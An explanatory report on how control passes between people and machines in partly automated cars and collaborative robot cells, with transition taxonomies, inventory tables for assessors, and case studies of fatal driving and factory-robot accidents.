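# Hand-over of control between people and machines in collaborative robotics and automated driving: how it creates risk and how to assess it

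## What a hand-over of control is, in a car and in a robot cell

A hand-over of control passes responsibility for all or part of a task from a person to a machine, or from a machine to a person. Hand-overs happen in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and in factories where people and robots work in the same space. A hand-over is called a takeover when the person takes control from the machine, and an activation when the machine takes control from the person. Restarting a robot after someone has been working next to it is an activation.

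A driver is reading while her car does all the driving in slow, dense motorway traffic. There has been a crash ahead that the automated system can't deal with, so an alarm sounds and a message to take over appears on the dashboard. The car keeps steering and braking for several seconds while she looks up, works out what is happening and takes the wheel. She then drives around the wreck.

Suppose a robot in an engine plant picks up a heavy metal part, carries it to a fixed spot inside its fence and stops. A light turns from red to green. A worker walks in, squeezes two switches on the robot's tool and leads the arm by hand, still holding the part, to the engine. Once the part is on the engine, he leads the arm back, walks out and presses a button. The light turns red and the robot goes to fetch the next part. *Understanding situational and mode awareness for safe human-robot collaboration*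 (Gopinath and Johansen, 2018) describes a laboratory cell for flywheel covers that runs in much this order.

The driver's scene has one takeover. The worker's has a takeover and then an activation, and the activation is the step where a slip could hurt someone, because the worker or a colleague might still be inside the fence when the robot starts. In both settings, a hand-over can leave the task with nobody in charge, with two parties in charge, or with a person who is not ready for it. These problems can all arise during the transition, the interval from the trigger until the receiver has stable control.

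*1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* is guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York for engineers who have to show that a robot or an autonomous system is safe. It calls the hand-over between human and machine "a particular concern", along with the situation awareness it may demand of the person. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The centre gives no accident figures for this concern, which is a judgement about where to look for hazards. It also considers any third party in the same environment relevant, which in a robot cell would include the colleague inside the fence.

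### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Most of the vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which this association of engineers wrote together with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The central term is the dynamic driving task, meaning all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six parts of it:

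- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the surroundings and recognising what matters in them
- responding to what turns up
- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals

The list does not include choosing a destination, departure time or route, so a person who makes only those choices while the car does everything else is not driving in this sense.

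A system does its share of the task only within its operational design domain, the conditions of road, speed, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a feature that works only on motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings. The limits of such a domain can be unclear. If the lane lines fade for a short stretch, the system may be able to continue by using its map and the car in front as guides. If the lines stay faded for longer, it asks the driver to take over. The system's assessment of its own limits therefore often triggers the hand-over, and the driver may see nothing on the road that explains it.

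The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a person could drive), and hand-overs matter most in the middle. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it throughout, watching the road and responding to whatever it misses. At Level 3, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain, and the person behind the wheel need not supervise but must take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles the fallback, which is SAE International's term for the response when something breaks or the car leaves its domain, so the person on board is a passenger. The car may still prompt that passenger to drive when the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep, it brings itself to a safe stop.

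The key difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is whether the driver must keep supervising. At Level 2, steering and speed control pass to the machine and back, but the driver formally remains the supervisor throughout. The driver may therefore never look away, and a warning before the system disengages is not guaranteed. At Level 3, the driver gives up supervision, and the request to take over must prompt the driver to resume it.

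Two of SAE International's examples of sensor failure show the difference. In the first, a camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature, where the driver has the same duty to supervise as at Level 2. The feature switches off at the moment the fault message appears, and the driver must steer at once. In the second, a radar fails in a Level 3 car. The system issues its request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds so that the person can resume driving in an orderly way. How many seconds a person needs is a separate and difficult question.

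A Level 3 driver need not supervise the system but must be what SAE International calls receptive. She should notice a request to take over, or a burst tyre pulling the car to the left, just as people notice a fire alarm without watching it. She is not expected to notice that a side mirror has lost its glass, because that does not affect the system's driving.

All these roles describe what the designer expects of people, whatever they actually do, as SAE International acknowledges. The manufacturer assigns the level, and no test can establish it from outside. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep against the rules still counts, by definition, as ready to take over, so the task is always assigned to someone on paper, even when nobody is in a state to perform it. Drivers can also fall into mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the machine is in and so about who is doing what. In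 *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, York's guidance for the automotive case, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3, and whose attention lapsed.

SAE International strongly discourages the everyday phrase "the driver has control" because "control" has several technical, legal and popular meanings. For example, a Level 2 driver with her hands in her lap is not steering, but she is still fully responsible for watching the road, so she has control in one sense and not in another. "Hand-over of control" is therefore clear only if the writer specifies which parts of the task pass, and to whom. What the law then requires of each party is a separate question.

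### What makes a robot collaborative

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot made or equipped to share a workspace with people. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, reports that 10% of industry respondents in a 2024 survey of working conditions said they used cobots. It also cites the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, which observes that most cobots today work beside people on separate or successive tasks rather than jointly.

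A label on a robot or a car is a poor guide to who is doing what at a given moment. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current international safety standard for industrial robot cells, avoids the term "collaborative robot", or "cobot". It treats only an application as collaborative, which means the robot together with its tool, its program, the workpiece and the equipment around it. The same arm poses different risks when it carries a box of paper tissues and when it carries a hot metal bolt. A collaborative application can also use a robot that nobody would sell as a cobot, such as the large industrial robot in Gopinath and Johansen's cell. SAE International likewise assigns levels of driving automation to features and not to vehicles, because one car can offer a Level 2 feature on one road and a Level 3 feature on the next.

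How much the two parties share varies a good deal. Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues, in *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction*, sort industrial work with robots into five types:

- The robot works alone inside a fence.
- The fence is gone, but person and robot keep to separate areas.
- They use the same area at different times, as when a robot prepares parts that a person then assembles.
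- They work in the same area at the same time, on different sub-tasks.
- They work on the same part at the same time.

The names for these types are used inconsistently. Manjunath and colleagues use "coexistence" for a person and a robot in separate areas, while EU-OSHA uses it for a person and a robot that share an area but have no task in common. Anyone assessing a cell is better off recording who is where, when, and what they are touching than relying on these names.

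The robot scale measures how close person and machine get, while the driving scale measures how they divide the task, so a cell can be at the top of one and the bottom of the other. Manjunath and colleagues liken the fenced cell to the "no autonomy" end of the driving scale, but the comparison does not work well because a fenced robot does its whole task without help. In driving terms, that looks much more like Level 4. SAE International classifies airport shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks for decades as Level 4.

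ISO's 2016 specification *Robots and robotic devices* includes four classic ways of keeping a person safe in a space shared with a robot. In a monitored stop, the robot halts when a person comes in, and the control system checks that it stays still while its power remains on. In hand-guiding, the robot moves only while the operator leads it by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, both may move at once, and the robot slows or stops to keep a protective distance from the person. In power and force limiting, the two may touch, and limits on the robot's force and pressure keep the contact from doing harm.

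Only hand-guiding gives the worker control of the robot's motion, so it is the closest match to a driver taking the wheel. In a monitored stop, the robot pauses its task while the worker takes over the space and the workpiece. With the last two methods, the robot may keep its task throughout, and the duty to give way shifts between the robot and the worker.

ISO has since moved most of the 2016 specification into the 2025 standard. The monitored stop is now one of the general safety functions, and the other three methods remain under collaborative applications. Each document has a separate clause on transitions. EU-OSHA treats the switch between autonomous and collaborative operation as a safety-critical function in its own right, so designers must take as much care over the hand-over as over the emergency stop.

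How a robot returns to autonomous motion depends on why it stopped. If a safety function failed, EU-OSHA wants the operator to restart the robot deliberately from outside the shared space. After an ordinary monitored stop, the robot can resume without a command as soon as the operator has left the space, so a safe restart depends on the sensors correctly detecting that the operator is gone.

### Handing over an object is something else

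Most of the large robotics literature on "handovers" is about passing objects. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) defines an object handover as a joint action in which a giver transfers an object to a receiver, and divides it into two phases. In the preparation phase, the two parties use speech, gaze or posture to agree on what to pass, when and where, and the giver grasps the object and holds it out. The physical phase begins when the receiver touches the object and ends when the giver has let go and the receiver has full control of it.

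A machine can hand over an object without handing over control, or the reverse. A robot that holds out a screwdriver keeps running its own program throughout. In the engine plant, the worker takes over the arm's motion while the arm still holds the part.

Handing over an object is also a hand-over of control when holding the object is the task, or the part of the task that matters for safety. If a robot passes a heavy casting to a person, the person also takes over responsibility for not dropping it. The general failures of a hand-over then become physical. Nobody has the load if the robot lets go too early, and both pull on it if the robot lets go too late. EU-OSHA notes that contention between human and robot is most frequent when both are reaching for the same object.

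### How far the comparison goes

Set side by side, a takeover in a Level 3 car and the hand-overs in a hand-guided cell line up like this:

| | Level 3 car | Hand-guided robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole dynamic driving task | Moving the arm and the part it holds |
| Trigger | Edge of the operational design domain, a fault, or the driver's own wish | The point in the work cycle that needs a person; later, the end of that person's work |
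| Receiver | The driver | The worker on the way in, the robot on the way out |
| Signal | Takeover request | Light and enabling switches on the way in, button on the way out |
| Fallback | The driver drives on or stops the car; some cars stop by themselves if nobody responds | Protective stop |
| Harm if it fails | A crash, with people outside the car also at risk | The robot strikes, crushes or traps a person in the cell |

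Hand-overs in cars and robot cells are similar enough that anyone assessing a robot cell can use questions that driving researchers have already studied, such as what the receiver was doing just before the signal. But a figure measured on drivers can't be assumed to hold for workers until someone has tested it on them, and several rows of the table give reasons to doubt that it will.

Robots and cars differ most clearly in their fallback. A protective stop, an automatic halt that permits an orderly restart, usually removes most of the danger from a robot, but a car that stops in its lane on a motorway still obstructs the traffic behind it. Even for a robot, stopping is not enough if it is pressing someone against a bench, and EU-OSHA mentions reversing the movement so that the person can get free.

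The timing of hand-overs also differs. The worker takes control of the arm at a known point in every cycle, so the likely problem is that routine makes him less careful. The driver may be asked to take over after a long period with nothing to do, for a reason she did not anticipate. She is also alone at the controls, whereas several operators may share a robot cell, and one of them can return control to the robot while another is still within its reach.

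Hand-overs also differ in direction. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, research on drivers has paid a great deal of attention to takeover, where a person must resume a task that a machine has been doing. In a robot cell, a worker who takes hold of a stationary arm is in a fairly good position. He is in a worse position during activation, when he gives control of the motion back to the robot, and the driving research may have much less to offer there.

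## Listing every transfer and who holds each part of the task

An assessor starts by listing every hand-over that can happen in the car or robot cell and recording who holds each part of the task before and after it. The rest of the assessment depends on this list, since nobody will analyse or test a hand-over that is missing from it, such as a restart.

The assessor can start with the designer's description of the machine, but it covers only the hand-overs the designer planned. Control can also transfer when people brush against controls, press buttons at the wrong moment or stop paying attention, so the assessor needs a way to find unplanned transfers.

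### States and transitions in driving

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, built a framework for comparing driving experiments that also works well as a basis for the list. They split driving into three tasks: steering, controlling speed and monitoring the road. A driving state is one way of dividing these tasks between the driver and the automation:

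- State 1: the driver does all three.
- State 2.1: the automation controls speed, and the driver steers and monitors.
- State 2.2: the automation steers, and the driver controls speed and monitors.
- State 3: the automation steers and controls speed, and the driver monitors all the time.
- State 4: as in State 3, but the driver monitors only some of the time.
- State 5: as in State 3, but the driver does not monitor at all.

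Monitoring is a matter of degree, so Lu and colleagues represent the driver's share of it as a number, alpha, from 0 (asleep) to 1 (fully aware of what is going on). Alpha is 1 in States 1 to 3, between 0 and 1 in State 4, and 0 in State 5.

SAE International's levels set out what the driver should be doing, whereas these states describe what the driver is actually doing. If two people drive the same Level 2 car and one keeps glancing at her phone, she is in State 4 and the attentive driver is in State 3. An assessor needs both descriptions because a mismatch between them means that someone is not performing an assigned duty.

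A transition is a change from one state to another, and not every use of the controls causes one. Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, give the example of a driver who changes the set speed of her cruise control without turning it off. This is not a transition, because the automation still controls speed.

When steering or speed control does change hands, Lu and colleagues ask who initiates the transition, who is in control afterwards, and whether the transition is required or optional. The answers give six types:

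- The driver takes control by choice. On a quiet motorway, she switches off adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front.
- The driver takes control because she must. She notices that the automation has failed without any warning.
- The driver gives control to the automation by choice. She switches the cruise control back on.
- The driver gives control to the automation because she must. She falls ill at the wheel and lets the car drive.
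- The automation gives control to the driver. It detects a crash ahead that it can't deal with and issues a takeover request.
- The automation takes control. The driver has not reacted to the car in front, and automatic emergency braking cuts in.

Three questions with two answers each would give eight types. There are only six because Lu and colleagues treat every transition that the automation initiates as required, since software follows rules and has no preferences. If the car only suggests switching, the driver still decides, so they count the driver as the initiator.

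The same transfer can be labelled in different ways. Lu and de Winter listed joining a platoon, a group of automated vehicles that drive together, as a transition that the automation initiates. A year later, Lu and colleagues gave it as an example of a transition that the driver initiates. Either could be right, depending on how the platoon works. The inventory should therefore record the press, signal or sensor reading that starts each transfer, as well as its type.

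The types are useful mainly for spotting a receiver who may not be prepared. Someone who takes control on their own initiative is usually ready for it. When one party starts the transition and the other ends up in control, Lu and colleagues want the first party to make sure that the other is able to drive. A takeover request is one such transition, and a worker restarting a robot is another. The robot is nearly always able to move, so the worker has to make sure that everyone is out of its way.

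### Transfers that are easy to miss

When a driver in a Level 3 car looks down at her phone or up from it, she stops or starts monitoring without touching the controls. Lu and colleagues call this a monitoring transition. It belongs on the list of transfers because it affects how well she can take over a moment later. At Level 2, it also determines whether anyone will notice what the automation has missed.

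Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, reports a simulator experiment with 41 drivers that supports this. In one condition, the car asked the driver to monitor the road when it was 12 seconds from a zebra crossing. If pedestrians then crossed, it issued a takeover request 5 seconds before it would have hit them. In the other condition, drivers got only the takeover request. The monitoring request drew drivers' eyes to the road, and they took over better and reported a lower workload and more trust in the system. Some of the benefit may have come from hearing about the crossing about seven seconds sooner. Even so, drivers were better prepared when the car first handed over monitoring while keeping control of steering and speed.

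Lu and colleagues assume that the automation is always monitoring, so their states track only the driver's monitoring. This assumption fails in robot cells where the control system has to switch off a sensor to let a worker in. An inventory for a robot cell therefore needs a column for which sensor or person is watching for people.

Their framework also leaves out failed transitions. They classify a transition only once it has succeeded, partly because intent is hard to define formally, and they don't count having nobody steering as a driving state. That is reasonable for sorting experiments, but an assessor is looking for these cases. The assessor can record what the person did and which parts of the task moved as a result, without settling what the person intended.

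Some transfers are partial. The driver may take over the speed but not the steering, or may share the steering with the car, as when the car applies a guiding force to the wheel. Other transfers are unintended, as when the driver's foot bumps the brake pedal.

A refused transfer needs a row even though it leaves everything as it was. If a driver presses the activation button, takes her hands off the wheel and doesn't notice that the car has refused, nobody is driving. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier notation, by Hoeger and colleagues in 2011, that did include refused transitions.

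### The flywheel-cover cell, step by step

Gopinath and Johansen built a cell for handling a cast-aluminium flywheel cover that weighs 20 kg and is about a metre across. Three or four operators work at the station, and a cycle takes about four minutes. The robot waits with the cover at the hand-over position, and a light curtain at the entrance to this position detects anyone who walks through its beams. Pressure-sensitive mats in the robot's work area trigger an emergency stop if someone is standing there.

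In the table, "nobody" means that the arm should be standing still.

| Step | Who controls motion | Who watches for people | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fetches the cover and carries it to the hand-over position | Robot | Light curtain and mats | Red lamp |
| Robot waits; the control system mutes the light curtain | Nobody | The operators | Green lamp |
| Operator squeezes two enabling switches and guides the cover to the engine | Operator | The operators | Both switches in their middle position |
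| Clamps come off and the cover stays on the engine | Nobody, unless the operator is still squeezing the switches | The operators | Position of the switches |
| Operator guides the arm back to the hand-over position | Operator | The operators | Both switches in their middle position |
| Operator presses three buttons at once | Nobody | The operators | Signal from the three buttons |
| Operator walks out | Nobody | The operators | Nothing |
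| Operator presses the mode-change button outside the fence; the robot starts its next cycle | Robot | Light curtain and mats | Red lamp |
| Someone walks through the active light curtain; the robot stops | Nobody | Light curtain and mats | Stop signal |
| Someone presses the reset button; the robot carries on | Robot | Light curtain and mats | Reset signal |

From the moment the lamp turns green until someone presses the mode-change button, the light curtain does not respond to anyone who walks in. During that time, the operators have to watch out for each other.

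The enabling switches determine whether the operator controls the arm or nobody does. A force sensor in the tool turns his push into motion. Without the switches, the arm would also move if a colleague bumped into the tool or a neighbouring workstation disturbed it. Each switch has three positions and lets the arm move only in the middle one, so the arm stops if he lets go or clenches his hand. He needs both hands for the switches, so the arm can't crush his hands.

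The restart takes two steps because someone outside the fence might press the mode-change button while the operator is still at work. Gopinath and Johansen therefore made the mode-change button work only after the operator has pressed the three buttons on the tool.

This still leaves a short gap while the operator walks out. He has already pressed the three buttons, so a colleague who pressed the mode-change button too early could start the robot with him inside. The mats would detect him only if he was standing in the robot's own area, and the light curtain would not detect him until he walked through it, because it registers only people who cross its beams. The two presses also don't prove that the other operators have left. The walk out is probably the most dangerous step in the table, but it is easy to leave off the list because nobody presses anything during it.

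The reset button is a second way to restart automatic motion. Gopinath and Johansen included it so that an accidental stop would not hold up production. Someone who breaks the light curtain by mistake may then be inside the fence, and the three-button check is part of the normal cycle, so the assessor has to ask separately who looks inside the cell before pressing reset.

### A cell on a moving line

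Gopinath and Johansen's second cell divides the task differently. One operator fastens light plastic panels to the underside of cars on a line that keeps moving, with about a minute for each car. The robot picks up a panel, matches its speed to the line and stays with the car while he works, so he never controls the arm. He takes over the space around it by squeezing an enabling switch on his nut-runner, the power tool he fastens with. The switch mutes the laser scanner that monitors the area. When he has finished, he steps out, presses a mode-change button and releases the switch. The scanner comes back on, and the robot moves away at high speed.

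The moving line can also end the operator's turn before he is ready. The green lamp starts blinking when the line is about to reach its end position. If he is still working when the line gets there, a light curtain triggers an emergency stop, because he might be stuck on the line or the robot.

Gopinath and Johansen also consider versions of this cell with fewer controls. Without the enabling switch and the mode-change button, the scanner mutes automatically once the robot and the line are moving together, and comes back on at the end of the line. The operator has less to keep track of, but he no longer confirms going in or coming out, so those entries in the inventory's proof column would be empty.

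### A Level 3 motorway trip

For cars, much of the list already exists. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, a Level 3 feature for motorways. It requires each car with such a system to carry a recorder that logs every activation, deactivation and takeover request, along with the reason for each request. There are eight possible reasons, including that the driver has switched on the indicator. In June 2026 a UN forum also adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems more generally, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

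The table follows a trip under these rules, with some mishaps added. "System" means the lane-keeping system.

| Step | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver joins the motorway | Driver | Driver | No active-mode symbol |
| She tries to activate the system and it refuses | Driver | Driver | Message on the display |
| She tries again and it activates | System | System | Active-mode symbol and a signal near her line of sight |
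| She starts reading, or looks up again | System | System, with or without the driver | Sensors that track her eyes, head or body |
| She unbuckles her seat belt | System | System | Takeover request |
| The car approaches her exit | System | System, then both | Takeover request |
| She takes over | Driver | Driver | Hands on the wheel, eyes or head towards the road |
| Her foot catches the brake while her hands are off the wheel | Driver slows the car, system steers | System | Takeover request |
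| Her knee knocks the wheel | System | System | Push too light or too short to override the system |
| She steers towards another car and the system suppresses her input | System | System | Entry in the recorder |
| The system brakes hard to avoid a collision | System | System | Visual signal and entries in the recorder |
| She ignores a takeover request and the car stops | System, then nobody | System, then nobody | Hazard lights on, system off |
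| She drives off again | Driver | Driver | Her own input to the controls |

The accidental touch of the brake is an unintended, partial transfer. If the driver brakes harder than the system, she overrides its speed control, but the system switches off only if she is also holding the wheel. Otherwise it keeps steering and issues a takeover request. This division of control matches Lu and colleagues' State 2.2, in which they assume that the driver is monitoring the road. A driver whose foot slipped while she was reaching for a bag is probably not doing so.

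The United Nations prohibits another partial transfer, in which the system switches off and the car automatically enters a mode that still steers or holds its speed. This change could easily cause mode confusion. The car is allowed to provide some corrective steering that fades away, so the driver and the car can both be steering for a short time after a takeover.

An assessor who copied the recorder's list would miss some rows. The car has to show the driver that it has refused to activate, but the recorder doesn't have to log the refusal. The recorder also doesn't have to log the driver looking away from the road or back at it.

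Restarts are also easy to overlook, because two stops can look the same but end differently. If the car stops because the driver did not respond, the system switches off and the car must not move again without her input. She can't reactivate the system until she restarts the engine. If the car stops to avoid a collision, the system stays active and may drive off by itself. The hazard lights come on in both cases, so someone walking up to help can't tell from them whether the car might move.

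Restarting the engine can also be a hand-over. The system must be off after each engine start, except when the car switches the engine off and on automatically, for example in a queue. The amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) includes a 2024 British proposal to clarify when the system may come back on by itself, and new wording on its status after an engine start, which the UN forum adopted in June 2025. An automatic restart needs its own row because the car may begin driving itself again without the driver pressing anything.

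## Why people take back control badly, and what accidents show

An inventory sets out who should hold each part of the task, but it doesn't show whether that person can do the job when it arrives. Automation itself tends to make people worse at it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of why, based on process plants and some examples from aircraft.

She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That usually leaves two jobs: monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Monitoring is dull, and takeovers are rare. Because a takeover comes when something has already gone wrong, it requires more skill than normal operation. An operator who had been running the plant by hand would be well placed to do both jobs, but with automation, operators no longer run it that way.

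Her paper is a short theoretical argument that draws on earlier studies of plant operators. Experiments and crash investigations have since supported much of it for drivers. The signs described below for robot operators are mostly predictions from her argument, not measurements.

### How a supervisor loses the task

Attention is usually the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. People are also more likely to miss hazards that are rare. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes two laboratory studies of this in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Viewers watched very short clips of driving. They could usually spot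 an obvious hazard in under half a second when half the clips contained one, but missed it 57% of the time when only 1% did. When a car almost never fails, the failures its driver has to notice are even rarer than the hazards in those clips.

A passenger would see a driver whose attention is drifting take long glances at a screen and short ones at the road. A robot operator whose attention is drifting may still be facing the arm, but chatting or starting his next job without looking at the status lamp.

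Operators also lose situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time. Automation can also hide a growing fault, because a controller may keep correcting for the fault until it no longer can. The operator then has to take over when the plant is hardest to control.

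*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which a car's automation failed without warning. During one drive, people only had to read electronic message signs along the road. During the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift, and they took longer to regain control and left their lane more often. Their eyes also moved erratically after the failure, presumably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for clues. The experimenters labelled the two drives Level 2 and Level 3, but a Level 3 system is supposed to issue a takeover request before it disengages, so the result is better evidence about the effect of looking away from the road than about the difference between the levels.

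A worker who walks into a stopped robot cell has a similar gap in his knowledge. He may not know which step the program had reached, or that a colleague has come in through the other gate. The gap shows when he reaches for the jammed part before working out which way the arm will move next.

People then trust the system more than its reliability warrants, which researchers call complacency. Guy Mangiamele, who runs a firm that tests new car technology, suggests in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that a good supervised system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. If his guess of 1,000 miles is right, someone who drives 30 miles a day would see nothing go wrong for about a month, which is long enough to stop checking. A better system fails less often, but it can also leave the driver less prepared when it does fail. Whether crashes go up or down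 overall depends on which effect is larger, and we can't tell that from this argument alone.

Some complacent drivers see the hazard but expect the car to deal with it, according to work by Victor and colleagues that the NTSB cites. The equivalent in a robot cell would be a worker who steps under a raised arm because it has always stopped for him.

Skills fade more slowly. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Such a driver would steer too far and then overcorrect. A robot operator would move the arm in small, hesitant jerks or have to look up the restart procedure. This is probably a smaller problem now than it will be later, because most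 of today's drivers learned on ordinary cars. Bainbridge had the same worry about the new automated plants of her time, which former manual operators were supervising. She concluded that the most successful systems, which need people least often, may require the most spending on operator training.

Mode confusion can affect even an alert, skilled person. A driver may take her hands off the wheel without checking the display. A robot operator may turn his back on an arm that he thinks is off when it is only waiting for a signal.

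### Giving the task to a machine that isn't doing it

A person can also try to hand over control to a system that is off. Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of an American football team, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, for years. In 2026, Carscoops reports, he bent down to pick up his phone because he wrongly assumed that the system was on. His car veered into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion.

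This is his own account from a press conference, and no investigation supports it. If it is right, the handover failed at activation, because he gave up the task and no machine took it over. His years of experience did not prevent this, and they may have made it easier for him to assume that the machine had taken over.

### San Antonio: nobody watching the road

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, was steering and holding the speed in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. A Honda stood in the centre lane with its heavily drunk driver inside. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. NTSB reconstructed the last half-minute from the car's own data and the layout of the road:

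| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | The car gave a visual alert and a chime because the driver had looked away from the road for at least 5 seconds |
| About 12 seconds | The Honda came into his line of sight |
| 8 seconds | The car gave the same alert again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 seconds | He looked at the screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 seconds | He looked at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 seconds | He looked at the screen |
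| 1.6 to 1.2 seconds | He looked at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 seconds | He looked at the screen |
| Last 0.2 seconds | He looked at the road |
| Impact | The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph; neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered |

The Honda's driver died. The Ford's automatic emergency braking had not detected the Honda as a hazard. The Ford's driver did not remember a collision warning, but one may have sounded. The module that would have logged it saved no data from the crash.

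Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake for no reason. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. The driver therefore had to start the takeover himself, but he had largely stopped monitoring. Two transfers failed, because nothing else took on the monitoring and he never began to take back control.

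The camera meant to detect inattention missed the driver's lapse because it sounded an alert only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. NTSB calculates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash looking away. During the last 5 seconds, the system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have been protecting himself, or he may have believed it, since he did keep looking up.

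Earlier in the trip, the car had twice switched to a mode that required hands on the wheel and prompted him to put them there. Both times he responded within two seconds. He could therefore react to a clear demand, but he did not remember getting one for the Honda.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, attention elsewhere

Eight days later, another Mach-E with the same version of BlueCruise hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia, killing both their drivers. One was standing outside his car and the other was getting out. The Mach-E's driver was drunk, with an estimated blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit, and was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph speed limit.

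Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car had alerted her for looking away. For the last 5 seconds, its camera recorded her as looking towards the windscreen. A still image taken 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at about the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a test driver look at a phone in that position in the same model of car, the system classified his gaze as on the road every time.

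The car's sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 49 feet away. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, they were tracking a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the stationary ones. The road layout would have let the driver see the stopped cars for about 5 seconds at most at her speed, compared with nearly 8 at the speed limit.

As in San Antonio, the driver stopped monitoring and never took over, but this time the gaze data wrongly indicated that the driver was still monitoring. An assessor who has written "eye tracking" in the inventory's proof column should treat it as proof only of where the driver's eyes are pointing.

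### Anhui: a takeover with no time left

In the Chinese province of Anhui, on 29 March 2025, the driver did take over. A Xiaomi SU7 was doing 116 km/h on an expressway at night with its Level 2 system on. Roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway, behind barriers. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, gives the times that Xiaomi released:

| Clock time | What happened |
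|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver-assistance system came on |
| 22:28:17 | The car issued a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car told the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver took control, steered left and pressed the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steered slightly right and pressed the brake pedal to 38% |
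| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hit a concrete barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |

These figures are the manufacturer's preliminary data, not the findings of an official investigation. The car's owner, whose fiancée was one of the three people killed, was sceptical of the company's statement.

If the times are right, the driver reacted about a second after the warning, which left between one and three seconds before the crash. At 116 km/h, a car covers about 32 metres every second. The driver took over but never gained stable control, so a log that recorded only whether the driver took over would show this as a success.

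The takeover failed mainly because the warning came so late. A warning is meant to help a driver who has missed something, and this one was of little use to such a driver. Even so, a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road and slow down for roadworks without being warned. Fortune (2025) also reported that the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel.

In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s in China. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025) attributes the recall to the risk that the motorway system would not adequately recognise or respond to extreme situations. The recall shows that the weakness was general, but does not establish what caused this crash.

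### Ajin: a robot that started with people inside

Regina Elsea, aged 20, had worked for about three months at Ajin's car-parts plant in Alabama. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the plant's fenced robot cells. Welding dust often settled on the sensors, and clearing it was routine.

Ajin's written procedure for entering the cell required workers to put the robots in manual mode and open a gate whose interlock shut off the robots. Each person then had to hang a personal padlock on the gate so that nobody could close it while anyone was inside. With this form of lockout, each person in the cell can prevent a restart.

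OSHRC's *Decision and Order*, from the US commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, sets out what a security camera filmed. The times run from the start of the video:

| Time in video | What happened |
|---|---|
| 45:55 | Elsea walked past a supervisor and entered a cell without locking out |
| 50:05 | A colleague entered a cell without locking out |
| 50:29 | Elsea entered another cell without locking out |
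| 53:25 | A team leader did the same |
| 1:00:00 to 1:00:10 | Workers and supervisors, including the assembly manager, gathered at the faulty cell and went in without locking out |
| 1:00:54 | Another supervisor followed them in |
| 1:01:21 to 1:01:30 | Elsea went in, and a robot started up and struck her |

The robot's arm crushed her against another machine while she stood a foot and a half from her supervisor. She died the next day. Ajin later admitted that the robot could not have started, whatever the trigger, if the workers had followed the lockout procedure.

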